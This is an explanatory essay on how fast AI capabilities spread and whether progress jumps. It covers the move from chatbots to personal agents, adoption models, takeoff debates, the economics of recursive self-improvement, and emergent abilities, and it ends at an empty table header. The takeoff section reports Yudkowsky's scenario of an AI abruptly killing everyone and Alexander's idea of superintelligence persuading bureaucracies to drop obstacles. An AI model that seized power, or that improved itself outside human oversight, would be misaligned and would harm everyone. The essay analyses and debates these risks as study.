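# How fast and how smoothly AI capabilities spread, from chatbots to autonomous agents

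## What is being measured, and how chatbots became agents

AI capabilities are the things an AI model can do, such as answering a legal question, repairing a faulty program or booking a train. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a website where anyone could type a question and get a written answer. Four years later, OpenAI and Meta offer software that sends email and makes purchases through a customer's accounts, and keeps working after the customer closes the app. Researchers, companies and governments want to know how quickly such capabilities spread from laboratories into ordinary work, and whether they do so gradually or in sudden steps.

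People disagree a good deal about how fast AI has spread, partly because they measure different things. AI can have spread at record speed as measured by sign-ups to a website and still have barely arrived as measured by national productivity figures.

### Three intervals

Here "capability" means what a model can do when somebody tests it under good conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Three intervals lie between a capability and a change in somebody's work, and people often treat them as one.

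The release lag is the time between a laboratory having a capability and the public being able to use it. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) wrote that the underlying model came from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. The public could use ChatGPT roughly eight to eleven months later. That figure somewhat overstates the lag, because OpenAI still had to train the base model further to hold a conversation. Any release lag depends on the chosen starting point, and a trained base model, a working prototype and a published result can be months apart.

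Regular use takes time to develop after a release. Adoption, the share of people or firms using a technology, depends heavily on what counts as "use". ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million users in January 2023, two months after launch, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), but that count can include people who tried the site once out of curiosity. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries, instead gives a weekly figure of at least 700 million people using leading AI systems. It puts adoption above 50% in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

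The last interval, from use to changed output, is the hardest to observe. A worker can use AI every day and produce no more than before, perhaps because checking the results takes up the time saved, or because a colleague later in the process still works at the old pace. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", in which performance in tests before release often seems to overstate how useful a system is in practice, because the tests leave out much of the complexity of real tasks. An ability can therefore reach the public and find users quickly but still take years to change what a firm produces.

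### From answers to errands

One way to date progress is by what users can delegate to the product. By that standard, there have been four product generations since 2022. A change in the models themselves, the arrival of reasoning models, made the later generations workable.

| Step | What the user hands over | Example and date | Technical addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | A question | ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Training on human ratings of conversations |
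| Assistant with tools | A question that needs fresh facts or a calculation | ChatGPT plugins, 23 March 2023 | Software that connects the model to a browser, a code interpreter and outside services |
| Reasoning model | A harder question | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Training to work through a problem in writing |
| Coding agent | A programming task | Codex, May 2025 | A reasoning model in a loop with files and test results |
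| Personal agent | A standing errand | Muse, 8 September 2026; Dots, 29 September 2026 | A cloud computer that stays on, memory, and access to the user's accounts |

ChatGPT rests on a language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Such a model is awkward to converse with unless it is trained further. OpenAI first had human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies from best to worst, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. Finally, OpenAI used these scores to train the chatbot through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs, the outputs are scored, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

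OpenAI trained ChatGPT with the same methods it had used for an earlier model, InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. Most people noticed the chat window and the free access. The number of users rose very abruptly, even though the techniques had developed fairly gradually.

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI was already working on WebGPT, a model that looks things up on the web and gives its sources. MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that the company might add this ability to ChatGPT within a few months, and it did so in less than four. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) explained that a model by itself can only "emit text", so another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Plugins supplied that process. One let the model read web pages, another ran Python code in a sealed environment, and others connected to services such as Expedia and Instacart. The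 browser plugin could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and OpenAI first gave access to a small group from a waiting list. Microsoft's new Bing already offered search, and ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023) judged that the upgrade put ChatGPT on par with it.

### The agents of 2023

Once a model can use tools, letting it use them repeatedly is a small step. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, acting through a tool, receiving the result, and acting again until the task is done. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies the tools and memory and keeps the loop going.

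Hobbyists built agents almost at once. On 30 March 2023, a week after OpenAI announced plugins, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a free scaffold for GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. After the user typed in a goal, AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 for a plan and a first command. It carried out the command, such as searching the web or writing a file, then added the result to the prompt and requested the next command. BabyAGI, by the investor Yohei Nakajima, worked similarly. Both drew enormous attention, but few people found real tasks that either could do unsupervised.

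AutoGPT commonly failed by repeating a step it had already finished, or by inventing a fact and then building on it. The record of a long job soon outgrew the amount of text GPT-4 could take in at once, so it lost access to earlier findings. Every turn of the loop also cost money. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 mainly to produce good text and replies, and a scaffold could not add the habit of noticing mistakes and backing out of them.

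Suppose a job takes *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p* independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job. The chance of finishing is *p* to the power *n*. With 50 steps and 95% reliability per step, an agent finishes about 8% of jobs. At 99%, it finishes about 61%. Hardly anyone would notice that four-point improvement in a chatbot, but it can make an agent reliable enough to be a product. The formula underestimates the success rate of a model that can repair its own errors, but models were slow to gain this ability. As late as February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows.

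### Reasoning models, coding agents and personal agents

Better models improved agents more than better scaffolds had. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its first reasoning model. Developers train a reasoning model by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes the training as teaching the model to use this written working, its "chain of thought", productively.

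ChatGPT's training had rewarded replies that people liked. For mathematics and programming, developers can instead reward correct replies, since a computer can check the answer or run the code. Bengio and colleagues explain that reasoning systems solve more complex problems by breaking a task into smaller steps, though this takes more computing power each time someone uses them. AutoGPT had also needed GPT-4 to break tasks into steps. Determining whether reasoning models sped up progress in general requires a comparison across many tests.

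Programming was the natural place for agents to start, because a program's tests show whether a change worked. Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code as a preview in February 2025, and OpenAI followed with Codex in May. The user describes a bug or a feature, and the agent reads and edits the files, runs the tests, and uses any error messages in its next attempt.

Agents for other office work appeared at the same time. OpenAI combined Operator, which acted on websites, with deep research, which compiled reports from many sources, to make ChatGPT agent. It had its own virtual computer and asked permission before consequential actions. The release notes, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025), date it to 17 July 2025 and mention filling in forms and editing spreadsheets. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs across connected apps and files.

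Personal agents followed within weeks. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) appeared on 8 September, and OpenAI presented Dots on 29 September. According to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026), people opened ChatGPT when they needed an answer and ChatGPT Work took on long-running jobs, whereas a Dot stays around after the user closes the chat. Muse and Dots each have their own cloud computer and browser. Meta says Muse can take on tasks such as selling a car or lowering a bill. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports an example from OpenAI in which a Dot noticed that its tester had forgotten to bill a publication for an article, prepared the invoice, and sent it once the tester approved.

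ChatGPT agent could already use a virtual computer, fill in forms and ask for permission 14 months earlier. The newer agents also stay on, remember what matters to their users, and can start work unprompted. These changes matter a lot to customers but seem modest as a technical advance. The agents also face limits that have little to do with ability. Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* noted that both still need supervision and that Amazon had blocked Muse from shopping on its site.

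Even the release date of Dots depends on what counts as a release. At launch, individuals had to pay $100 a month, and customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK could not get them. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 subscribers, and to Europe, nine weeks later, on 2 December. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that computing cost had kept Dots off the cheaper tier. For most customers, then, Dots became available when they were cheap enough to run, some time after OpenAI had them working.

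### When progress counts as a jump

Calling progress "smooth" or "abrupt" means little until somebody says compared with what. A workable definition starts from the earlier trend. Take a measure with a history, fit a line to the past results, and extend the line to the date of the new result. Then:

jump in months = (new result − result the trend predicts) ÷ earlier progress per month

Suppose the best score on some index has risen by one point a month and the trend predicts 60 for September. A model that scores 66 that month represents a jump of six months. A model that scores 60.5 is only half a month ahead, which is probably within the ordinary scatter, so progress has been smooth. For quantities that grow exponentially, the jump can be calculated in doublings. If something doubles every six months and the new value is four times what the trend predicted, the jump is two doublings, or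 twelve months.

Under this definition, if scores start to climb twice as fast from some date on, without a sudden rise at that date, progress has become faster but has not jumped. Companies release models every few months, so each new model should beat the last by a few months' worth of progress. A gain of that size follows the existing trend and doesn't count as a jump either.

Most of the measures in use are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring, used to compare models. When the best models score close to the maximum, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September 2026 and powers Dots, illustrates both saturation and the difficulty of judging jumps in capability. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI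 says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The scores below come from OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, which compares the model with the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best listed model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar environments) | 7.8% | 99.9% | 30.2% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% | 52.6% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% | 31.4% |
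| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% | 73.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.6% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 60.9 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

On ARC-AGI-3, this looks like one of the most abrupt advances on record. The last row, a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, shows almost no change, and a model from Anthropic was already ahead on it. Part of the contrast comes from the tests. Scores on GPQA Diamond were already close to the maximum, so no model could have improved much on it. OpenAI also ran Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two changed settings, which OpenAI says better match real use. A large gain in one skill also has less effect on a combined index than on a test of that skill alone.

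The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. Astra scores 42 points higher on Terminal-Bench Science than OpenAI's previous model, but only 12 points higher than the best model from any other developer. The 12-point gain is the right measure of progress at the frontier, meaning the best general capability any model has reached at a given date. Converting any of these gains into months of progress would require a longer history of scores on each test, so "generational leap" still describes only some rows of the table.

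Other measures, such as price and user counts, can follow quite different curves from test scores. Forlini reported that OpenAI puts the cost of GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from November 2026, at about one-seventh of Astra's on more challenging everyday tasks. A drop like that can look sudden on a price chart while top scores barely move, and it can bring an old ability to millions of people for the first time. User counts jumped with ChatGPT, even though its base model was most of a year old.

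Economic effects are likely to look smoother than any of these, because thousands of firms start using AI at different times and each has to rearrange its work before its output changes. Productivity statistics can therefore stay smooth during a large jump in what the models can do, and may not reflect that jump until several years later.

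## Theories of how technology spreads and why progress might jump

Firms and people start using a new technology at different times, and economists have described the result with an S-shaped curve since the 1950s. If F(t) is the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t, the logistic curve is

F(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the date when half of them have adopted, and k sets the speed. The curve follows from assuming that F grows at the rate k × F × (1 − F). Users (F) show the technology to non-users (1 − F), so adoption is slow while there are few users to learn from, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again once few non-users remain.

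F reaches 10% at ln 9 / k years before t0 and 90% at ln 9 / k years after it, so going from 10% to 90% takes 2 ln 9 / k years, or about 4.4/k. If k is 0.5 per year, that is 8.8 years. At the same k, the earlier climb from 1% to 10% takes 4.8 years, and people outside the trade may hardly notice it.

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves like this to the spread of hybrid corn across American states. He found two separate delays. Seed companies had to breed hybrids suited to each region, and they served the best markets first. Farmers then switched faster where the extra yield was worth more to them. For AI, the corresponding delays are the release lag and the time users take to adopt. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers explained the S-shape by differences between people: a few adventurous users go first, and most others wait to hear how it went.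 In 1969 Frank Bass added a term, p, for people who adopt without copying anyone, so that F grows at the rate (p + qF)(1 − F), where q measures copying. When p is zero, this is the logistic curve again. When p is large, a product skips the slow start. Adoption in ChatGPT's first two months seems to reflect p more than q, since press coverage sent millions of people to a free website.

Nobody knows in advance how many users a technology will eventually have. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, allows for this in a model of AI automation by replacing the 1 in the numerator of the logistic formula with a ceiling. Early on, a technology that will stop at 20% of firms can follow almost the same path as one that will reach 80%, because both grow nearly exponentially. Fast early growth is therefore poor evidence of how widely a technology will be adopted.

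### Why useful technology can spread slowly

A factory owner in 1900 could buy an electric motor and gain very little from it. Many owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that drove all the machines. The big gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work was done.

The economic historian Paul David found that electricity took almost four decades to show up in productivity figures after Edison opened his first central power station. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, recounts this finding. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings. They also had to hire and train differently, because workers in the new factories had more autonomy. Economists call such changes complements,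 meaning investments that a technology needs before it raises productivity.

Complements can even make productivity appear to fall. Suppose 100 workers produce 100 units a year, and the firm takes five of them off production to redesign the work around AI. Output drops to 95 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 5%. The better workflow is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output. Once it is in place, the same 100 workers make 110 units, and measured productivity rises to 10% above its original level. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve.

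Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, judged that recent American figures match the J-curve, but these figures are weak evidence for it. US statisticians had just cut their job count for March 2025 by almost 900,000, which changes any productivity figure based on that count. Productivity would also be flat if AI were not very useful. The J-curve differs from that explanation only in its second half, when productivity has to rise.

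### "AI as Normal Technology" and the replies to it

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread as electricity and the internet did, with large effects that take decades. They distinguish progress in AI methods, such as language models, from progress in applications and from adoption. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk, divides adoption into two stages and gives every stage of the process, including methods and applications, its own measure and obstacles.

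| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Applications | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliability, and the work of fitting a model to a real job |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

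Their best example of an obstacle is a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. Errors like this are a good reason for hospitals to adopt such tools slowly.

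Narayanan and Kapoor also compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improve through a loop of practice and correction. AlphaZero took hours, but self-driving cars have taken over two decades because developers could not safely put cars that drove badly on the roads to collect data. Much of what office workers know is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

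Scott Alexander replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the two had looked at the most cautious users, although the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a budget and training sessions to install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of these. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. He thinks AI fits easily into work because it is general and somewhat like a human colleague.

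Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that deployment is not the same as diffusion. They cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Both sides have survey evidence, and most of the gap between 76% and 12% probably comes from what the surveys counted as use.

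Alexander's more important argument is that capable AI could remove its own obstacles. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars took two decades because current AI learns inefficiently, which could improve. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models. If they build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), he expects it to help overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

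Greater ability helps with some obstacles more than others. A better agent can read a firm's files, write the software that connects it to the firm's systems, and make fewer mistakes, which should shorten the application stage and part of the learning curve. Greater ability helps much less with a hospital's legal liability, or with a company that refuses access, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the important limits are external ones like these. They concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI.

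### Gradual or abrupt takeoff

Writers on AI risk use "takeoff" to mean the transition from AI that has little influence on the world to AI that has overwhelming influence. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as taking months or years, and a fast one as taking minutes to days.

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

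He reasoned that someone will build very powerful AI before anyone builds incredibly powerful AI. Many developers are competing, and a somewhat worse version would already be worth a great deal, so one of them will sell that version before a better one exists. He thought AI that could raise growth to 50% a year would arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, most likely by years rather than months or decades.

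Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about self-improving AI since 2001, expects no such warning. In his main scenario, growth stays around 5% a year until an AI abruptly kills everyone. One of his reasons is that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains, but only humans developed science and industry, so a modest change in design can have enormous effects. He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where a small change can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows by itself. This happens when the average number of further splits set off by each splitting atom rises from slightly below one to slightly above one.

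Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, so the ability could appear suddenly as a by-product, whereas AI companies deliberately look for useful abilities and should find weak versions early. This seems convincing for abilities that companies test and sell, such as programming, but less so for abilities that nobody is measuring.

World output is also an awkward measure of takeoff. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that AI can improve steadily and still have no major effect on the economy until late. For example, if AI-driven production starts at 0.1% of output and doubles every year while everything else grows at 3%, total growth is about 4% in the fifth year and 30% in the tenth.

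The history of other technologies provides partial evidence on this dispute. The same research group that lists Bostrom's definitions also looked for inventions that landed far above historical trends, measuring each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found some very large jumps, but they were uncommon. Nuclear weapons were an extreme case, since the energy released per kilogram of explosive rose by a factor of thousands almost at once. But the group found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, because the early bombs were so expensive. The group chose trends that people suspected of jumping, so its sample probably overstates how often technologies jump. On this evidence, a jump in AI is possible but not the default expectation, and any jump may show up on one measure and not on another.

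Even continuous progress can leave very little time to react. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of all jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Alexander likewise says his group's model has no discontinuities, only very fast growth. Much of the disagreement about takeoff is therefore about how fast progress will become, which a smooth record so far does not settle.

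### When AI speeds up AI research

The strongest reason to expect a steep curve is that AI can help to build better AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this feedback would keep itself going. They start from a standard research production function by the economist Charles Jones:

improvement per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of L^λ / A^β. With β above zero and a fixed number of researchers, progress slows as they use up the easy ideas. That has been the usual pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where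 steady progress has required ever more research.

AI adds a loop. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues speak of self-sustaining acceleration if the growth rate keeps rising while human labour and computing power stay fixed. Their condition uses elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

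(1 − β) + (elasticity of improvements to capability × elasticity of capability to A) > 1

To quantify the condition, they combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort, and rewrite the condition as a product that must exceed 1.

| Factor | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly triple each year |
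| Rise in research effort per extra point of capability | Unknown | No study measures it directly |
| Points of capability per unit rise in ln A | 6.5 | Past models' scores compared with their training computing power |

The points are from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. Acceleration sustains itself if each additional ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

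Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 put their own speed-up from AI at about fourfold, which is very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% per point, because 1.09 to the power 16 is about 4. The product is then roughly 0.6, short of the threshold. On a steady path in this model, feedback of that strength still makes algorithms improve more than twice as fast as they would from growth in staff and computing power alone. However, progress slows if staff and computing power stop growing.

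The conclusion that AI is below the threshold is fragile. The paper also lists a 2026 estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold. With only that figure changed, the required gain falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough. An average over 16 points can also understate recent gains. If the speed-up had gone from twofold to fourfold over the last four points alone, each of those points would have added 19%. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, the return to research is lower and the threshold higher.

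Even a real acceleration could be short. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also end one. Two of these researchers wrote in a July 2026 note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that they did not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

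*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a similar model around a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. Above 1, small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1. A faster benchmark trend therefore doesn't by itself show that the feedback sustains itself.

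### Capability and adoption as separate axes

Feedback inside laboratories could make models improve very fast while most workplaces change more slowly. Chen multiplies the share of tasks that AI can do by the share of those tasks that firms actually hand over. If AI can do 60% of tasks and firms automate 10% of these, it does 6% of all tasks. A weaker AI that can do only 20% of tasks would change work more if firms automated 80% of these, because it would do 16% of all tasks.

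AI capability and adoption can each advance quickly or slowly, in any combination. Narayanan and Kapoor predict slow effects even if capability improves quickly. Conversely, if models stopped improving tomorrow, adoption could still grow as firms spent ten years learning to use the ones they have. Capability may also improve quickly in only some fields. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress could accelerate in work that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, well before it does in messier jobs.

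*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Forecasters who don't make this distinction can seem to disagree when they are answering different questions. The report cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but whose median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Question wording accounts for some of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

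### What each theory predicts

| Theory | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic adoption | ln(F / (1 − F)) rises in a straight line with slope k | Adoption that repeatedly stalls and surges |
| Productivity J-curve | Measured productivity stalls or dips, then rises, first in firms that reorganised | No rise years after firms have reorganised |
| AI as normal technology | Better models barely change hours of use or firms' output for years | Output that jumps within months of a new model, even in regulated industries |
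| AI removes its own obstacles | The delay between release and regular use shrinks as models improve | Equally long delays for each new product generation |
| Gradual takeoff (Christiano) | Weaker versions sell first, and new models land near the trend | A broadly capable model far above trend, with no weaker forerunner |
| Sudden takeoff (Yudkowsky) | Ordinary growth, then an abrupt gain | Years of very high growth before the most powerful systems arrive |
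| Self-sustaining research feedback | Capability growth speeds up even with staff and computing power held constant | Progress that slows as soon as those inputs stop growing |

Several of these theories are hard to test with data from 2022 to 2026. Companies have kept adding researchers and computing power, so nobody has seen what AI-assisted research achieves without those additions. Smooth progress supports Christiano's view but is only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, because Yudkowsky also expects fairly ordinary economic growth until the jump. The claims about adoption are easier to check, because we can observe how quickly firms adopt each new generation of models.

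## Scaling experiments: do abilities appear suddenly?

Researchers can look for jumps experimentally by giving the same test to several models that differ mainly in size and checking whether scores rise steadily or suddenly. These experiments have produced one of the most reliable patterns in the field, as well as the best-known claim that AI abilities appear without warning.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a lot of text. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and better predictions bring the loss closer to zero. A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the resources that went into training. A simple version is

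loss = (C0 / C)^a

where C is the computing power for training, and researchers estimate the constants C0 and a from smaller models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves span more than seven orders of magnitude. The curves are also very flat. The philosopher Toby Ord told 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, that each halving of the error takes a million times as much computing power. That makes a about 0.05.

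A smooth fall in loss doesn't guarantee smooth gains on any one task. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, very little of which is long addition, so a model could learn to add while its average loss hardly changed. Tests also convert the model's probabilities into scores, and the scoring method can affect the shape of the performance curve.

### The claim of emergent abilities

Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Using only earlier results, they plotted each model's score against its training computation and looked for curves that stayed at the level of random guessing and then rose well above it. Their main chart covers eight tasks and five model families. The models usually saw a few worked examples in the prompt and had no further training for the task.

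| Task | Model family | Parameters | Training computation (operations) where scores left chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common errors) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
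| Word in Context (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

These thresholds are approximate. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the ability to add five-digit numbers could have appeared anywhere in that range. Factors other than size also matter. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance although larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models did not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

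Researchers can mistake a model's failure at one scale for a flaw in its design. On the Word in Context benchmark, GPT-3 stayed at chance even at its largest size. Its developers suspected a design flaw and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later scored above chance without that change, using about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3.

Wei and colleagues also checked the loss on six of the BIG-Bench tasks. It fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still at chance, so these models were improving even though their scores were not. Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answers to get partly right.

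### How the scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the way tests were scored explained most of the apparent jumps in ability. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and independently gets each digit right with probability p. If the test gives a mark only for a perfect answer, the expected score is p⁵, which stays low until p is fairly high and then rises steeply. If the test counts wrong digits instead, the expected number is 5 × (1 − p), which falls steadily as p rises.

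| Chance of getting each digit right | Perfect answers | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 30% | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong digits falls by one with each row, but perfect answers stay near zero for three rows and then rise sharply. The models in the top two rows would probably both score zero on a 100-question test.

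Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers had four or five digits, the share that were perfect jumped as the models got larger. They then rescored the same answers by how many tokens had to change to make them correct, and the jump became a steady rise. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models got perfect answers more often than chance.

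On BIG-Bench, two scoring rules accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. One requires an exact match, and the other, the usual rule for multiple choice, gives a mark only if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. A model's probability for the right option can rise from 20% to 45% without improving its score if another option is still more likely. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored Google's LaMDA models on those multiple-choice tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

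### Which jumps survive, and what small models can predict

Some jumps remain even when scoring gives partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at different points in training, using MMLU and a Chinese exam set called C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score all began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. The last two measures are continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot fully explain the jumps.

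Luck in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared addition models that differed only in their random seed, which sets random choices such as a model's starting values. The models' results fell into two clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. A laboratory that trains one model at each size could therefore see a jump because one run landed in the better cluster by chance.

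*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that scoring explains some reported cases of sudden abilities but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes in continuous scores and in models' internal representations during single training runs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, adds that mixing easy and hard questions can hide smoother progress on each kind. It recommends separating questions by difficulty and varying the prompts before calling an ability emergent.

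Developers can sometimes predict a larger model's task scores from those of smaller models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also predicted the pass rate on a subset of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. But in 2025 Lourie, Hu and Cho pooled published results and found that task scores followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Developers can forecast the loss much better than they can forecast when a particular ability will appear.

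### Long tasks multiply small errors

An agent completes a task perfectly only if it gets every step right, just as a model must get every digit right in the five-digit sum. For agents, though, this all-or-nothing score is often the right one. If an agent books four trains correctly and the fifth for the wrong day, the traveller still misses the fifth train. The jump in perfect answers matters a great deal to the customer, even though it may reveal little about what changed inside the model.

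If every step succeeds with probability p and any error is fatal, the number of steps an agent completes with 50% success is

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

This gives an H of about 69 steps at 99% reliability and about 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate roughly doubles H. The next table shows this for an agent whose error rate halves every seven months.

| Month | Reliability per step | Steps completed with 50% success | Chance of finishing a 200-step job |
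|---|---|---|---|
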